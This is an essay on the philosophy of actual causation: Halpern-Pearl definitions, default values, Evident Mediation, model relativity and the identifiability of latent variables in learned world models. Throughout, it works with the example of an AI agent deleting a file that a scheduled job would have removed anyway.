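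The default state is also not always clear. Hitchcock says in everyday biology people stay alive unless something kills them, but a physiologist might regard death as the default, because staying alive takes constant work by the body. In the story of Lazarus, whom Jesus raises from the dead, the default is that he remains dead. An engineer thinking about storage would say the file persists unless something removes it, but an administrator thinking about a nightly clean-up might say a temporary file is normally gone by evening.

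Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ranking raises a similar problem. For Bogus Prevention, they assign rank 0 to situations with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 to those with only one, and rank 2 to those with both, and conclude that the antidote is not a cause. But the actual situation has only the antidote and the witness has only the poison, so both have rank 1. The witness therefore counts, which makes the antidote a cause. To get their verdict, we have to rank poisoning as less normal than giving an antidote.

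McDonald's version of the story also gives the right result, because the bodyguard adds the antidote every morning, which makes the actual situation entirely normal. But the bodyguard's habits seem irrelevant to whether the antidote saved the king on a morning when there was no poison.

Norms, including office rules, can affect which events people call causes. Halpern and Hitchcock cite an experiment by Knobe and Fraser about a department where administrative assistants may take pens from the office but professors may not. People were more likely to call it a cause when a professor took a pen than when an assistant did, in otherwise similar circumstances. McDonald objects that a complete theory would have to say which norms count and how to weigh them when they conflict. Norms could easily conflict for an AI agent, whose deletions might be frequent but against company policy.

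Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that a modeller could make any causal claim false by ranking the actual situation as more normal than every witness. They reply that psychology and law limit which rankings are reasonable. For example, if a seat belt meets the legal standard but breaks in an extreme crash, a court would blame the circumstances rather than the belt.

### Adding the missing structure

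The philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer reject default values and say that the simple model of Bogus Prevention leaves something out. They require a model to include enough events to capture the "essential structure" of the situation. Hitchcock had already stated this condition, but he thought choosing an appropriate model was "more a matter of art than science". McDonald agrees with Blanchard and Schaffer that the simple model leaves something out, but objects that they do not say which structure is essential. If we can tell only by checking whether the verdict seems right, the condition explains nothing.

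McDonald's own answer uses two kinds of mediating variable. A variable W mediates between X and Z if X appears in the equation for W and W appears in the equation for Z. W fully mediates if adding it to the model removes X from the equation for Z, and partially mediates if X remains there.

Suppose that only Suzy throws a rock at a window. Let X be whether she throws and Z whether the window breaks, so that Z = X. If we add a variable W for whether her rock hits the window, then W = X and Z = W. W fully mediates the effect of X on Z, since the throw affects the window only through the hit. Leaving W out is harmless, and every finite model must leave out many such variables.

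In Bogus Prevention, let K = 1 if the antidote neutralises poison in the coffee. The equations become

K = Y ∧ ¬X, Z = X ∨ K.

Poison (X) affects what happens to the king (Z) both directly and by giving the antidote something to neutralise (K). X appears in the equations for both K and Z, so K partially mediates between X and Z. Without K, the model merges these two routes, and we cannot hold one fixed while we change the other. McDonald argues that definitions of actual causation rely on being able to vary them separately.

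She therefore proposes a condition called Evident Mediation. It requires an apt model to include every event that would partially mediate between two variables already in the model, provided that adding the event would leave the model accurate.

Once K is in the model, the antidote is not a cause under any version of the HP definition. Survival depends on the antidote only if there is poison, and in that contingency the king dies if K is set back to its actual value of 0. The overdetermination story needs no such variable, because both rocks hit. The two stories therefore no longer share an apt model, and default values aren't needed to distinguish them.

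McDonald uses the same idea to answer Hall, who argued that only default values could distinguish active protection from a mere safeguard. A neighbourhood patrol causes a family to sleep peacefully if it stops a burglar, but is only a safeguard if no burglar comes. A variable for whether the patrol stops a burglary distinguishes the two cases.

### Applying the condition to the deleted file

In the three-variable model of the file, SR is exactly the kind of variable that Evident Mediation requires. When we add it, we get

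SR = S ∧ ¬A, G = A ∨ SR.

A appears in the equations for both SR and G, so SR partially mediates between A and G. AR would be a full mediator, so including it is optional. With SR in the model, the agent's deletion is a cause under every version of the Halpern-Pearl (HP) definition, and the job is not. Partial mediation is a reason to add SR besides getting the expected answer.

The condition also prevents a designer from excusing the agent by treating the job as background. In a model with only A and G, the file is gone whatever the agent does. But if we added SR, its equation would be SR = ¬A, and the equation for G would be G = A ∨ SR. The condition therefore still requires SR, and once the model includes it, the agent's deletion is a cause. McDonald makes the same argument about a backup who would have thrown a rock if Suzy had not.

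It even helps with the merged variable Q, which recorded AR and SR as a pair and made the job a cause again under the updated definition. We cannot add SR to that model, because SR is not distinct from Q. But we can add an earlier event, the job finding the file still on the drive. Let J = 1 if it does, so that

J = S ∧ ¬A, Q = (A, J).

J partially mediates between A and Q, so the condition requires J. If we freeze J at 0 and set A to 0, the file survives. The agent's deletion is a cause by itself again, and the job is not. This works only because there is a separate event for J to represent.

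### Does Evident Mediation demand too much?

McDonald argues that a finite model can satisfy the condition, even though a cue ball knocks another ball into a pocket only if nothing blocks it, it doesn't explode, and so on. Variables for these possibilities would not mediate. With no obstacle on the table, nothing blocks the ball whether or not anybody strikes it, so blocking does not depend on the strike. If the model already has a variable for a possible obstacle, then blocking does depend on the strike, and the model needs a variable for blocking too. Similarly, a model of the king's coffee with no antidote, and no variable for one, does not need a variable for neutralisation, and a model of the file does not need variables for every disk fault that might have occurred.

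McDonald also considers a case where Billy's rock exerts a gravitational pull that keeps Suzy's on course. Representing that interaction would take at least two new variables, one for the position of each rock. The condition requires only variables that would partially mediate if we added them one at a time, so the model can omit the interaction. This keeps models finite, but it seems somewhat arbitrary, since an interaction that takes two variables to describe could matter as much as one that takes a single variable.

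The railway is a harder test. Take a model with only F, for whether the engineer flips the switch, and D, for whether the train arrives. Let L = 1 if the train is on the left-hand track, so that

L = ¬F, D = F ∨ L.

L partially mediates between F and D, so Evident Mediation appears to require it. With L in the model, the flip counts as a cause of the arrival, as in the two-track model, contrary to common intuition. One could reply that the train was certain to take one track or the other, which would rule out setting both F and L to 0. But the same argument could be made about the file if the job was certain to run. Evident Mediation therefore applies equally to both cases unless we make different assumptions about what was possible in each.

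The condition can also be too weak. With the added variables, Bogus Prevention and the file case have the same equations, and the assassin's change of heart corresponds to the agent's deletion. Every version of the HP definition therefore implies that the change of heart caused the king to survive, although the antidote would have saved him anyway. This seems less natural than saying that the agent caused the file's loss, though some people may accept it. Gallow's theory can distinguish the two cases, because refraining from poisoning and staying alive are defaults, whereas deleting a file and the file being gone are not.

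McDonald discusses another case that Evident Mediation does not settle. A bodyguard spills antidote into the king's coffee. An assassin who is obliged to poison the king but doesn't want to kill him sees this and adds the poison, knowing it will be harmless. Evident Mediation requires a variable for neutralisation here too, but the antidote still counts as a cause of the king's survival under the definition McDonald uses. Many philosophers find this wrong, because the antidote protected the king only from a threat it had itself brought about. Blanchard and Schaffer suggest that the fault may lie in the definition of causation rather than the model. McDonald is inclined to accept that the antidote is a cause, but grants that theories with default values have an advantage for anyone who disagrees. Hitchcock's account, for instance, does not count the antidote in a similar story as a cause,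 and he reports that many people, though by no means all, agree.

It may be hard to know whether a model satisfies Evident Mediation. McDonald suggests looking for obvious omissions and checking whether the model's verdicts match intuition. She argues that this doesn't make the condition circular, since whether an event partially mediates does not depend on anybody's intuitions. But checking verdicts against intuition makes it harder to use a model to correct intuitions, because a person who dislikes a verdict can claim that some variable is missing. McDonald replies that this person has to find the variable. For a drive with a few known programs, an engineer could do that by interfering with one program at a time, but it would be much harder for a system whose parts nobody has fully listed.

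### Criteria that serve a purpose

According to McDonald, James Woodward suggested in 2016 that we may have to settle for heuristics or defeasible principles instead of the conditions sought so far, which would decide every case. A defeasible principle gives a reason to prefer some variables, but other reasons can outweigh it. Which reasons matter most depends on the situation and the purpose of the inquiry.

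Halpern and Hitchcock similarly ask whether a choice of variables would make the model's predictions about observations and interventions inaccurate, misleading or incomplete. Several choices may pass this test. After a serious road accident, a traffic engineer may say the cause was the design of the road, an educator may say it was poor driving lessons, and a sociologist may say it was the pub where the driver got drunk. Halpern and Hitchcock regard all these answers as reasonable and say that suitable variables can accommodate each of them.

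McDonald thinks this attitude suits causal explanation better than causation itself, and that it is too early to give up on stricter conditions. Still, the variables that people need when they build an impact measure depend on what they want to know. To find out whether the agent's command removed the file, they need a variable such as SR. To find out how much worse off the user is the next morning, they may need only G and a comparison with what the job would have done. They should choose the question before they look at the verdict, because otherwise a developer who wants to excuse the agent could choose the second question after the file is gone.

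## Is actual causation relative to a model or a feature of the world?

Suppose the agent's developer and the user who lost the file each build a model of the drive. The developer assumes that the job was certain to remove any file the agent left, and in that model the agent's deletion is not a cause of the loss. The user allows that something might have stopped the job, and in that model the deletion is a cause. Before asking which of them is right, it helps to separate three claims that people often run together:

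- **Variation:** different models of the same events can give different verdicts about what caused what.
- **No privileged model:** none of these models gives the one correct verdict.
- **Dependence on us:** what caused what depends on what people think, say or care about.

There is plenty of evidence that what counts as a cause varies with the choice of model. But it doesn't follow that no model is privileged, because some models may be worse than others. Woodward's *The problem of variable choice* (2016), for example, grants that different variables lead to different causal conclusions and still assumes that some choices are better.

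Even if no model is privileged, causation might be relative to a model without depending on us. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the platform. Neither standard is privileged, but her speed relative to the platform doesn't depend on anyone's opinions.

McDonald distinguishes objectivity from realism in *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*. Causation is objective, in her sense, if questions about it have determinate answers, and we should be realists about it if the answers don't depend on minds or language. Someone could therefore be a realist about causation and deny that it is objective.

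### Real equations, chosen variables

Halpern and Hitchcock observe that philosophers usually try to analyse actual causation as a chemist analyses a molecule. They think this approach overlooks that actual causation is only a small part of causation. They accept that judgments of actual causation are partly subjective because the modeller chooses the variables, but it doesn't follow that causation as a whole is subjective.

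On this hybrid view, the structure of dependence is real and the selection of actual causes serves human purposes. This explains why people who agree on all the equations can still disagree about causes, as they do in experiments where their moral beliefs differ. Others have reached similar positions from Woodward's interventionist theory, which defines causes by what would change under interventions. *Methodology, ontology, and interventionism* (2015) defends that kind of theory as a contribution to method rather than metaphysics. Statham (2017) studies how chemists control reactions and concludes that interventionism leads to a version of pragmatism about causation.

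However, choosing the variables ourselves does not by itself make the verdict subjective. In the five-variable model of the file, the agent's deletion is a cause under every version of the HP definition, whatever the developer would prefer. To conclude that the verdict is subjective, one must also assume that only our purposes can favour one accurate model over another, which realists deny.

Halpern and Hitchcock think there are limits on which variables a modeller can choose. If two people shoot at a victim and a lawyer claims that one of them killed him before the other could, the lawyer's model needs a variable whose value depends on which shot was fatal, such as the side on which the bullet entered. The lawyer also needs evidence for that value. In the file example, the drive's log could provide that evidence.

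### Rosenberg and Glymour's criticism

In their BSPS review of Halpern's book, Ian Rosenberg and Clark Glymour hold that when a machine of known design gives the wrong output, there is a fact of the matter about which component failures caused it and which repairs would fix it. They argue that Halpern's modified definition handles a certain faulty machine correctly but fails for people whose actions fit the same equations.

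In their example, a gang leader orders an obedient henchman to join him in shooting an enemy. Both fire at once, and either shot would have been fatal. Let GS = 1 if the gang leader shoots, HS = 1 if the henchman shoots, and ED = 1 if the enemy dies:

HS = GS, ED = GS ∨ HS.

Under the modified definition, the leader's shot is a cause, because without it the henchman would not have fired either. The henchman's shot is not a cause, because the leader's would have killed the enemy anyway. Nor is it part of a cause, because the two shots together are not minimal. If GS and HS were components of a machine, this would be the right answer, because the engineer should replace the first component, which sets off the second. In the gang's case, Rosenberg and Glymour call the result morally intolerable.

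Making the henchman less reliable doesn't help. Suppose he obeys with probability *p*. When he obeys, his shot is not a cause, for the reason just given. When he disobeys, the leader's shot kills the enemy, and the henchman's inaction is not a cause either. So the probability that what he did was a cause is zero for any *p*.

But this result depends on the variables. GS covers two events, the leader's order and his shot. If we give the order its own variable, O, the equations become

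GS = O, HS = O, ED = GS ∨ HS.

Now the two shots together are a cause under the modified definition, because neither makes a difference alone, and the henchman's shot is part of that cause. The two models differ on a factual question, whether the henchman would have fired if the leader had given the order but the leader's gun had jammed. In an obedient gang he presumably would, so the second model is accurate. The criticism still applies to a henchman who fires in response to the leader's shot rather than the order, though the updated definition would then count both shots as causes.

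Rosenberg and Glymour's objection about normality is stronger. They find at least four rules in Halpern's book for which witnesses count: a witness must be at least as normal as what happened, or the most normal available, or the most probable, or the one that takes the fewest interventions. They argue that Halpern brings in new rules when earlier ones fail, and that all of them have trouble with the broken bottle, which the modified definition handles well by itself. For instance, one witness for Suzy's throw takes two interventions, stopping her throw and keeping Billy's rock from hitting. The situation where neither child throws also takes two, and it is equally a witness for Billy's throw, so counting interventions doesn't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's.

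This is a problem for the hybrid view if it relies on normality to select causes. The verdict changes with the rule, even though everyone agrees about what happened to the bottle. Halpern and Hitchcock answer that law and psychology limit which rankings are reasonable, but that doesn't settle which rule to apply to a ranking. Rosenberg and Glymour conclude that the theory should not be used in court.

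### Can a theory remove the relativity?

Realists can try to remove the reference to a particular model by saying that an event is a cause if it counts as one in at least one apt model, even if nobody has built that model. If the conditions for being apt don't depend on us, then whether the event is a cause doesn't depend on us either.

Woodward made a similar move for general causal relations between variables. In his 2003 theory, X is a direct cause of Y relative to a set of variables if some intervention on X would change Y while the other variables in the set are held fixed. Chains of direct causes determine which variables are contributing causes. Strevens objected that the facts about contributing causes would then depend on one's perspective, as McCain puts it in *Interventionism Defended* (2015). Woodward replied in 2008 that X is a contributing cause of Y, without qualification,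 if it is one relative to at least one set of variables.

In *Woodward and variable relativity* (2018), Georgie Statham agrees with McCain in rejecting one form of Strevens's objection, which is that leaving out variables would make obviously false causal claims true. But Woodward also wants to avoid relativity to background conditions, where X is a cause of Y under some conditions but not others. Statham argues that his theory then counts too many things as causes unless he restricts it.

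The file example reveals another problem with the 2008 definition. When the job is due, changing A changes G only while something holds SR at 0. Under the definition, that is enough to make A a cause of G without qualification. But an administrator who can restrain the agent and cannot change the job cannot save the file, so learning that A is a cause of G doesn't tell her what she can control. *Variable relativity of causation is good* argues that removing variable relativity conflicts with the practical aim of Woodward's theory, and that he should have kept it.

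### McDonald's argument from background possibilities

McDonald argues that realists about causation have to accept a different kind of relativity. Her argument has five premises:

1. One event caused another only if an apt model shows it, and an apt model must be accurate.
2. Whether a model is accurate depends on which background facts we hold fixed.
3. We cannot avoid the choice by holding nothing fixed.
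4. If every choice of background is acceptable, some events count as causes that don't seem to be causes.
5. Nothing independent of us rules out exactly the unwanted backgrounds.

She concludes that actual causation holds only relative to a modal profile, which specifies how the situation could have gone differently, given what we hold fixed. She uses the but-for test throughout for simplicity, since she thinks a more complex test would not affect the argument.

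The second premise extends what McDonald said about the railway tracks. Suppose a switch can light either of two lamps but not both, because there is only enough wire to close one circuit at a time. If we hold the amount of wire fixed, a single variable must represent both lamps, but if we allow that there could have been more wire, each lamp needs its own variable. Whether the variables meet the conditions for an apt model therefore depends on which background facts we hold fixed.

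The truth of the equations also depends on which possibilities we consider. Alice, a pigeon, pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. She sees a scarlet chip and pecks. Suppose a model has one variable for whether the chip is red and another for whether Alice pecks. The claim that she would peck if the chip were red is true if we hold the factory's products fixed, because any red chip would then be scarlet. It is false if the chip could have been any colour, because it might have been crimson. This is awkward for Halpern and Hitchcock, who hold that the world determines the equations once someone has chosen the variables.

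The developer and the user disagree in the same way. If we hold fixed that the job removes any file it finds and that nobody restores the file, a single variable must represent both removals, as with the lamps, and the agent's deletion is not a cause. If a lock could have stopped the job, the two removals can have separate variables, AR and SR, and the agent's deletion is a cause.

To support the third premise, McDonald first argues that no single model can represent every possibility. She borrows Hausman, Stern and Weinberger's example of a gas cylinder with a plunger that can be locked or left free. When the plunger is locked, its position fixes the volume of the gas, which affects the pressure. When it is free, the weight on top fixes the pressure, which affects the volume. Unlocking the plunger therefore reverses an equation instead of just changing a value. A realist could answer that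 one set of equations might cover both cases with "if locked" clauses, since neither case contains a loop. That would require a looser definition of a causal model than McDonald's, but it would not make causation depend on us.

Her other argument is harder to avoid. If we allow every physical possibility, almost everything causes almost everything after it. A car parked near Seattle in 1932 could, however improbably, have travelled through a wormhole to Wuhan and exploded in time to kill the first person with COVID-19. The fact that it was parked would then be a direct cause of the pandemic. Glymour, Spirtes and Scheines had made a similar point about general causation in 1993. One might object that the wormhole alternative packs a long series of events into one value of one variable. Splitting them up would make the parked car an indirect cause, but that hardly helps anyone who wants to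 penalise an agent for what it causes.

Narrow backgrounds also produce unwanted causes. The Queen asks the Prince of Wales to water her plant, but he eats biscuits instead and the plant wilts. The greenhouse is unlocked only from 12:00 to 12:15, when the biscuits are out in a tearoom twenty minutes away. If we hold these facts fixed, he could either eat the biscuits or water the plant, but not both. Eating the biscuits then counts as a cause of the wilting. If the biscuits give him a stomach ache, his failure to water the plant also counts as a cause of the stomach ache.

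One could rule out these backgrounds by requiring models to represent all and only the serious possibilities. McDonald replies that philosophers explain "serious" in terms of what is likely or normal. Neither has a single measure, and a measure that matched people's causal judgments would have to include moral and social norms. The theory would either include these norms and no longer be realist, or leave them out and fail to match the judgments it was meant to explain.

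McDonald prefers to say that eating biscuits caused the wilting given the lock and the layout of the palace, but not given that the Prince could have done both. People tend to prefer backgrounds that hold in most everyday situations, because what they learn about causes then applies elsewhere. That preference is ours, but once we fix the background, what causes what is not up to us. McDonald therefore accepts that no model is privileged but denies that causation depends on us. In *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, she argues that the problem extends beyond causal models to any theory that explains actual causation through counterfactuals or general causal dependence.

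### The best realist reply

A realist can accept that accuracy depends on the background and still say that some models stay accurate across more backgrounds than others. "Red" groups together shades to which Alice responds differently. If the variable has a value for each shade, the equation for her pecking is true whether or not the factory could have made other colours. For the Prince, we can use separate variables for eating and watering, and add variables for the lock and for where he goes at noon. Going to the tearoom leads to the biscuits and, given the lock, keeps him from the plant, but the biscuits themselves have no effect on the plant. The realist's rule would be to prefer models that stay accurate across the widest range of backgrounds, and this rule doesn't refer to anyone's interests.

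The rule needs a limit on which alternatives it allows, because otherwise it would count the parked car as a cause of the pandemic. A realist might allow only alternatives that a small, local physical change could have produced shortly before the event. In arguing for the fifth premise, McDonald considers likelihood and normality, the measures she finds in the literature, so her argument doesn't rule out a physical limit like this.

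One problem with such a limit is that someone must say how small and how local the change has to be. Another is that it could count too much as a cause. A small change in the Queen's plans might have led her to water the plant, so her failure to do so would count as a cause of the wilting. If a small fault could have stopped the train on either track, the engineer who flipped the switch would count as a cause of its arrival. The realist could accept these verdicts and say that we don't mention such causes because doing so would be unhelpful. McDonald explains our preference for some backgrounds similarly, and she grants that any metaphysical theory conflicts with some intuitions.

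Her argument therefore seems strong as a claim about the accuracy of models. To show that causation itself is relative, she would also have to rule out every realist limit on the background, and she has not ruled out all of them.

### Putting the alternatives into the causal claim

Contrastivists say that an ordinary causal claim leaves out one or more alternatives. On Jonathan Schaffer's version, one event rather than some alternative causes another event rather than some alternative. Hitchcock's papers from the 1990s add alternatives only to the cause. The Prince's eating biscuits rather than watering the plant caused it to wilt rather than thrive. This claim becomes false if we replace "watering the plant" with "taking a nap".

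McDonald explains that people can use causal models, whose variables already have alternative values, without being contrastivists. The usual analysis requires only that some suitable alternatives exist, and if they do, the event is a cause without qualification. For a contrastivist, different alternatives give different causal claims, each of which is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks.

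This helps when people have different outcomes in mind, such as the time the file vanished and whether it was gone by evening. But the developer and the user may both be comparing deletion with inaction, and a missing file with one that is still there. They disagree about whether the job could have failed, and the job's failure is not an alternative to either the cause or the effect. McDonald's view covers this disagreement because a modal profile includes alternatives for the whole situation. She describes her view as plausibly a demanding form of contrastivism.

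### Who is mistaken about the file?

On all of these views, the developer and the user can be wrong about ordinary facts, such as whether the job was due or how it handles a locked file. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest assigning probabilities to different equations and contexts, which would give a probability that the agent was a cause. The views differ on what the developer and the user could still dispute once they have these facts right.

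A realist who thinks one verdict is correct must still conclude that at least one of the developer and the user is mistaken about what the agent caused. Even if all the developer's equations are true, the developer could be wrong because the model is not apt. If a small fault could have stopped the job, the physical limit described above would favour the user. Rosenberg and Glymour's point about machines is less decisive here, because saving the file would have required stopping both the agent and the job, which no single repair would have done.

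On the hybrid view, if both models are accurate, both parties can be right about how the drive works, though one may have chosen a model that doesn't suit the purpose. If they also agree about the purpose and differ only about what is normal, their dispute is about norms.

A contrastivist would ask two people who disagree about what caused an outcome to state their alternatives. If their alternatives differ, they haven't contradicted each other. If their alternatives are the same, one of them is wrong, unless they are assuming different backgrounds.

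McDonald's view allows both to be right even then, if each claim is relative to its own background. The user is right that the agent caused the loss relative to a background where a lock could have stopped the job, and the developer is right that it did not relative to one where nothing could have. Each would be mistaken to make the same claim relative to the other's background. They may still disagree about which background to use when deciding who pays for the file, but they would no longer be disagreeing about what caused its loss.

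## Can a learned world model be shown to contain the true causal variables?

The developer and the user wrote down their variables by hand, but an agent that learns its own world model gets its variables from training. It receives screenshots, logs or sensor readings, and training turns these into latent variables, which are unnamed quantities that the model infers. To run the HP test inside such a model, we would need to know that one latent variable stands for the agent's deletion and another for the job.

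### How training produces latent variables

The term "world model" covers many systems. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive dynamics models, generative video models and learned simulators, among others. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, analyse a common design with two parts. An encoder h turns each observation xₜ, such as an image, into a short list of numbers h(xₜ). A predictor F takes those numbers and the agent's action aₜ, and predicts the numbers for the next observation. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the average of

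‖h(xₜ₊₁) − F(h(xₜ), aₜ)‖²,

which is the squared distance between the prediction and the encoding of what came next. An encoder that gave every image the same numbers would reduce this to zero, so training also forces the encodings to vary, for example by requiring them to follow a standard normal distribution. Researchers call this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Unlike many other world models, it never tries to redraw the image.

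This objective does not refer to files or jobs. Two encodings score equally well if they make the next encoding equally easy to predict, whatever their individual numbers represent.

Videos often don't show which action caused a change, so some developers train models without action data to infer an action-like variable from the change between frames. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes this approach. A model trained this way on recordings of a shared drive might learn "a file vanishes" as a single kind of change, whether an agent or a scheduled job removed the file.

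### A lever and a draught

Suppose a robot works in a room where a lever opens a gate and a draught can slam a door. Let L be the lever's position, from 0 (at rest) to 1 (fully pulled), and let D be the draught's strength, from 0 (still air) to 1 (strong). The gate opens if L is at least 3/4, and the door slams if D is at least 3/4.

An encoder might learn these two latent variables instead:

z₁ = L + D and z₂ = L − D.

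Replacing L and D with z₁ = L + D and z₂ = L − D loses no information, because L = (z₁ + z₂)/2 and D = (z₁ − z₂)/2. We can rewrite any predictor that uses L and D in terms of z₁ and z₂ without changing its predictions. The variables' statistics may not distinguish the two pairs either. If L and D are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then so are z₁ and z₂.

Now the robot pulls the lever while a strong draught is blowing. L and D are both 1, so the gate opens and the door slams. Pulling the lever did not cause the door to slam under any version of the HP definition, because L does not affect the door.

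In the learned model, z₁ is 2 and z₂ is 0. If we set z₁ to 0 and leave z₂ alone, L and D both become 0, so the gate stays shut and the door doesn't slam. That makes z₁ = 2 a but-for cause of the gate opening and the door slamming. An engineer who had labelled z₁ "lever", because it rises whenever the robot pulls the lever, would conclude that the robot slammed the door. But setting z₁ to 0 also stills the air. To undo only the pull, we would have to lower z₁ and z₂ by 1 each, and nothing in the learned model distinguishes that combination from any other.

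The same mixing would be a problem for control. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) imagine a household robot that must slide a cup to the left without moving a knife. If one latent variable mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, a correction meant for the cup can also move the knife.

### Which changes of variables preserve the HP verdicts?

Renaming the variables is harmless, and so is rescaling each one separately, as long as the rescaling can be undone. We could measure the lever in degrees, for instance, or replace A with a variable that is 1 when the agent leaves the file alone. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) states the condition formally. Each learned variable Zⱼ must satisfy

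Zⱼ = ψⱼ(Z\*π(j)),

where Z\* stands for the true variables, π is a reordering and ψⱼ is an invertible function of a single variable.

To see why this preserves the verdicts, take a causal model M and rewrite its equations in the new names and values to get M′. Then for any set of variables **X**,

(M, u) ⊨ [**X** ← **x**]φ if and only if (M′, u) ⊨ [**X′** ← **x′**]φ′,

where the primes mark the translated variables, values and outcome. Every version of the HP definition consists of conditions of this form, together with choices about which variables to hold fixed. Because the variables correspond one to one, every choice available in M is also available in M′, so both models give the same actual causes. A normality ordering carries over too, if we translate the situations it ranks.

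Mixing the variables can change the verdicts, even when it loses no information. In the three-variable model of the file, A and S are both 1, and neither is a but-for cause of the loss. Suppose an encoder learns A correctly but replaces S with R, which is 1 if exactly one of A and S is 1. We can work out S from A and R, and the equation for the file becomes G = A ∨ R. R is 0 here, so changing A to 0 while holding R fixed would prevent the loss, and A is now a but-for cause. Another encoder might learn R and S instead, which would make S the but-for cause. If A and S behave like two independent fair coins, then so do A and R, so their frequencies don't show which pair is the original one.

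| Variables besides G | Actual values | Equation | But-for cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and S | 1 and 1 | G = A ∨ S | none |
| A and R | 1 and 0 | G = A ∨ R | the agent's deletion |
| R and S | 0 and 1 | G = R ∨ S | the job |

In the model with A and R, setting A to 0 while R stays at 0 saves the file, so the agent's deletion is a cause under every version of the HP definition, and R = 0 is not. But R can stay at 0 when the agent leaves the file alone only if the job is not due, so the intervention on A has also cancelled the job.

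A perfect match for one variable is therefore not enough. In this model, A matches the agent's deletion exactly, and an engineer who checked it against the drive's log would find no errors. The verdict still changes because the other variable is different, so holding it fixed means something different in the world.

Some weaker guarantees recover only groups of variables, with the variables inside each group still mixed. These guarantees are also not enough for HP verdicts. Merging AR and SR into the pair Q made the job a cause again under the updated definition, although Q determines both AR and SR.

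### What makes the variables recoverable?

Hyvärinen and Pajunen studied this problem in 1999, and in 2019 Locatello and colleagues applied a similar argument to neural networks meant to learn one variable for each factor in their data without labels. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) summarises both results as showing that latent variables cannot be recovered from unlabelled data without additional structure. A particular encoder might still happen to find the right variables, but no one could confirm this from the data alone. Any guarantee therefore needs further assumptions or a different kind of data.

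Recording the agent's actions isn't enough by itself to show that a model has learned the true causal variables. *CausalWAM* (2026) points out that two models can agree on the whole joint distribution of observations and actions even though their latent variables differ by an arbitrary invertible transformation.

Interventions help because they usually disturb some variables and leave others alone. Suppose L and D are independent and each has variance 1. Then the covariance of the mixed variables is

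Cov(z₁, z₂) = Var(L) − Var(D) = 0.

Now somebody else works the lever more vigorously, so the variance of L rises to 4, while the draught stays the same. L and D are still independent, but the covariance of z₁ and z₂ rises to 3. This gives a learner that searches for variables that can change one at a time evidence against z₁ and z₂.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) proved identifiability results of this kind without assuming a particular form for the causal mechanisms or knowing which variable each intervention affected. They count variables as recovered if they are correct up to relabelling and an invertible rescaling of each one, which is what the HP definition needs. More ambiguity can remain with fewer or weaker interventions, and *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) notes that the available interventions typically determine how much.

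Running a separate experiment for every variable would be impractical in a large system. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) shows that a logarithmic number of interventions can be enough, even if each affects several unknown variables at once. The paper also gives guarantees for finite data, whereas many identifiability results assume that the learner knows the exact distributions. Its method recovers the latent causal graph, the targets of the interventions and the matrix that mixes the latent variables.

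Time can help too, if the variables depend on their pasts in sufficiently different ways. BISCUIT (Lippe and colleagues, 2023) combines time with information about interventions, which it gets from a robot's recorded actions. It assumes that each causal variable behaves one way when the robot interacts with it and another way when it doesn't. When the robot touches the lever, L's behaviour changes and D's does not, which helps to tell them apart.

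### Recent results for predictive world models

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study a version of JEPA that forces the encodings to follow a normal distribution. They assume that the true latent variables are independent and normal, and that each changes from one observation to the next according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. They prove that the best possible encoder then recovers the latent variables up to a rotation or reflection. The reason is that distorted features are harder to predict. A linear feature keeps a correlation of ρ with its next value, while a purely quadratic one keeps only ρ². If ρ is 0.9, these are 0.9 and 0.81, so any curvature in the encoding costs accuracy.

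In simulations with up to 2,048 latent variables, a linear map from the encoding explained more than 99.9 per cent of the variance in the true variables. The results for a simulated two-jointed arm depended on how the data were collected. With randomly sampled poses, the share explained reached 95 per cent. With recordings of a trained policy controlling the arm, the true joint angles never explained more than half of the variance in the encoding. Klindt and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy, which keeps the arm in a narrow range of poses. The same problem could affect an agent that learns mainly from its own goal-directed behaviour.

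Even when the theorem's assumptions hold, the learned variables may be a rotated or reflected copy of the true ones, and this can mix the lever with the draught. For example, the model could learn (L + D)/√2 and (L − D)/√2 instead of L and D. Training for better planning need not undo the mixing. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner does equally well with rotated variables if its cost function doesn't change under rotation, as when the cost is the distance to a goal. The proof doesn't cover a cost on moving only the lever, because that cost would change.

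Zhang and colleagues extend the analysis to models that receive actions. Their latent state s changes according to

sₜ₊₁ = Csₜ + Baₜ + noise,

where the matrix C describes how the state develops by itself and B describes the effect of the action. They prove that the best encoder and predictor recover the state and its response to actions up to one shared rotation or reflection. But every such rotation achieves the same minimum loss, so adding actions doesn't separate the lever from the draught.

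Their theorem also requires the agent's actions to vary when the state is the same. If the action is always a fixed function of the state, aₜ = Ksₜ, the data determine only the combination C + BK. Many pairs of C and B fit equally well but give different predictions about what another action would have done. A little random variation makes the effect of actions identifiable in principle, but a predictor with small training error can still be very wrong about alternative actions. If the random part of the action has standard deviation σ, there is a predictor whose squared error on more varied actions is 1/σ² times its excess error on the training data, or 100 times for σ = 0.1.

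This is a direct problem for the but-for test. Suppose the agent always deletes temporary files at noon. Its records then contain no temporary file that it left for the job, but the test depends on what would have happened to such a file. The model could predict every ordinary day correctly and still be wrong about what would have happened to that file.

### Using footprints to undo the rotation

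Zheng and colleagues found a way to remove the remaining rotation without labels or interventions. Their method, DSReg, uses each latent variable's dependency footprint, meaning the parts of the observation that the variable affects. In the room, L affects the part of the image that shows the gate and D affects the part that shows the door, while L + D and L − D each affect both parts. DSReg takes a trained encoder and searches for the rotation that leaves the fewest dependencies between latent variables and parts of the observation.

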